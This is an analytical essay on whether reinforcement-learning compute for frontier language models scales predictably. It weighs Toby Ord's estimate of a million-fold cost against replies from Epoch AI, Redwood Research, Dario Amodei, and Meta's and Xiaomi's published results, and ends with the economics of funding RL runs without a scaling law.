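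Each generation from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times more pretraining compute than the last. Ord cites estimates that this improves performance about as much as using 1,000 times more inference compute. By his reasoning, RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference for the same improvement, which means a million times more RL compute. In November 2025 he expected perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning ability from RL, and then "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling".

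Oxford Martin AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), also by Ord, offers a possible explanation. In pretraining, each token gives the model up to 16 bits of information early on and perhaps 3 bits later. In RL with a pass-or-fail reward, the model gets at most 1 bit per attempt, which may run to 10,000 tokens or even a million. Ord warns that these figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that one bit about whether a plan worked may be worth more than many bits about the wording of a forum post. He suspects that RL's main drawback will be narrower skills, because pretraining text covers thousands of subjects that nobody chose to teach.

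### How well the argument has held up

The arithmetic about the low base is sound, but the slopes are uncertain. Even the rounded scores in the second step give a figure of about 4,300 rather than 10,000, because a small difference in slope becomes a large difference in compute. The comparison with pretraining is weaker still. Ord cites Jones's Hex study for it, but that study found that ten times more training had the same effect as about 15 times more compute during play. A hundred times more training would then match 225 times more inference and, by Ord's method, 225², or about 50,000, times more RL, which is a twentieth of his figure.

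Comparing OpenAI's models gives an even lower estimate. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, o3 scores 6.5 points above o1 after a tenfold increase in RL compute. GPT-4.5 scores 10 points above GPT-4o, perhaps after a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. If both gains continued at the same rate, 100 times more pretraining compute would raise the score as much as about 1,200 times more RL compute. Two pairs of models are too few to establish this, and the index favours the kinds of task that RL trains. But the million-fold figure clearly depends on the choice of benchmark.

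In one of its two main replies, Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) argues that a better training recipe can steepen the RL line. It notes that the best recipe in the study by Khatri and colleagues improved more than twice as fast as a common older one. If OpenAI could also double its slope, the 10,000-fold increase in Ord's third step would shrink to 100-fold. This is only a possibility, because the experiments in that study were much smaller than OpenAI's. But OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient while it was a minor expense.

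Epoch AI also responds to Ord's conclusion that progress will depend on ever more expensive answers. It agrees that much of the benefit of RL comes from letting models think for longer, but the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by very roughly 5 to 10 times a year. In April 2025, one OpenAI model needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% on a set of hard mathematics problems. By December, a newer one needed 5 million, at about a third of the total cost.

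Developers can also get more information from each attempt. Xiaomi's model writes 16 answers to each task, averaging at least 110,000 tokens each. A pass-or-fail test can't distinguish between two answers that both pass, so other models compare the answers and give more credit to the more accurate and efficient ones. This grading took 12.7% of the RL budget. Over the whole run, scores on DeepSWE, a programming test, rose steadily with spending, from 58.4 to 72.6 for Xiaomi's larger model and from 48.7 to 65.7 for its smaller one. However, Xiaomi was still in the part of Ord's range where gains take relatively little compute.

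In chess experiments by Shen and colleagues, the best share of total compute to spend on reinforcement learning (RL) rose from about 20% for a 50-million-parameter model to about 28% for a 680-million-parameter model. If large language models are at all similar, DeepSeek was spending far too little on RL in January 2025 and had good reason to spend more. However, these results don't support spending ten times as much on RL as on pretraining.

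Progress in 2026 contradicts Ord's broad conclusion more than his narrow one. His broad conclusion was that pretraining had stalled and labs might be losing the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence. OpenAI's pretraining loss then began to fall about seven times as fast as before, and its models produced groundbreaking mathematics. But because pretraining and RL both improved, nobody outside the labs can tell how much each contributed. Labs also kept adding RL. When Meta released Muse Spark 1.2 in August 2026, it said it had "significantly scaled up training compute on coding tasks" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Introducing Muse Code and Muse Spark 1.2*). Testing whether cheap growth in RL has ended would require the leading companies' RL compute for successive models, which they don't publish.

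Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale* cautions against expecting better RL tasks to push progress above its existing trend. Companies constantly shift effort to whatever seems most productive, so the trend already includes the gains from these shifts.

### Does RL have a trend like pretraining's?

Ord's estimates persuaded Dwarkesh Patel. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel wrote that people were trying to "launder" the prestige of pretraining, which had been almost as predictable as a physical law, to justify optimism about RL. He said RL had "no well fit publicly known trend". This was slightly too strong, because Khatri and colleagues had published well-fitted curves two months earlier. But their short-range forecasts are far from a general trend over many orders of magnitude.

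In the February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei told Patel, "We're seeing the same scaling in RL that we saw for pre-training." He said that models from Anthropic and other companies improve log-linearly on a wide variety of tasks, not only mathematics contests, meaning that their scores rise by the same amount each time training is multiplied by ten. He expected RL to become more general as the tasks became more varied, just as language models had when OpenAI moved from the mostly literary text of GPT-1 to the broad web pages of GPT-2.

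Amodei has seen data that outsiders haven't, but he gave no figures, and Anthropic benefits if investors believe him. Log-linear growth alone doesn't make the two trends equally dependable, because a lab still has to know when the growth will stop being log-linear and whether the next task will have the same slope.

In a 2017 memo called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", Dario Amodei argued that compute, data and a few other things mattered most in AI. The memo covered the RL used for Go and Dota as well as language models. He told Dwarkesh Patel that he still held the same view. If so, one of the people deciding on these budgets had expected more compute to improve RL results for years before anyone had a formula for the improvement.

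Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (April 2026) acknowledges that large RL runs are "notoriously prone to instability" but says the company's new system gives "smooth, predictable gains". Its curves show that the share of successful attempts on the training problems rose log-linearly with the number of training steps, as did the share of problems the model solved at least once in 16 attempts. Accuracy also rose smoothly on tasks the model hadn't been trained on.

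The improvement carried over to new tasks, which answers part of Patel's doubt. But Meta published no prediction made before the results, so they don't show that it could have forecast the run. Meta also plotted the curves against training steps instead of compute. On some tests the model's answers grew longer, then shorter, then longer again. The compute per step therefore probably changed, and a line that is straight when plotted against steps may not be straight when plotted against FLOP.

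In the same announcement, Meta evaluated pretraining more rigorously than RL. It fitted a scaling law to a series of small models and used it to compare recipes, finding that the new recipe needed less than a tenth of the compute that its previous model's recipe needed to reach the same ability. For RL, it reported the progress of a single run.

### Spending without a law

Suppose a manager has spent $5 million on pretraining and can add an RL run for $200,000. If a successful run would make the model worth $5 million more, the expected gain exceeds the cost whenever the chance of success is above 4%. She can believe the chance is that high without a scaling law, especially after a competitor has released a model that works. If the RL run cost $5 million and offered the same benefit, success would have to be certain just to break even.

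A lab can also raise its RL budget in stages and stop when the score levels off. Much of the growth in RL since 2024 probably happened this way, with each success justifying a larger attempt. Unpublished scaling curves may have helped, particularly at OpenAI, so the growth doesn't clearly show that labs spent without forecasts. But DeepSeek's account suggests that a promising trial and a low price can be enough to justify spending more.

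That weakens the strongest version of the claim that labs moved compute to language models because only pretraining could be forecast reliably. Labs evidently will pay for reinforcement learning without a public scaling law when the gains per dollar are large. Deep RL on games did not offer such gains in 2020, since OpenAI Five had cost nearly as much as GPT-3 and a better Dota player would have earned almost nothing.

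The weaker versions, in which forecasts guide the size of a run or help to justify it, fit the period better. Researchers at Meta worked on the first large forecasting study as RL runs were becoming expensive, and the company was advertising predictable gains six months later. Forecasts become much more useful as a lab goes from risking 4% of its training budget, when they have little value, to planning to spend as much on RL as on pretraining. xAI seems to have reached that level of spending by July 2025, three months before the study came out.
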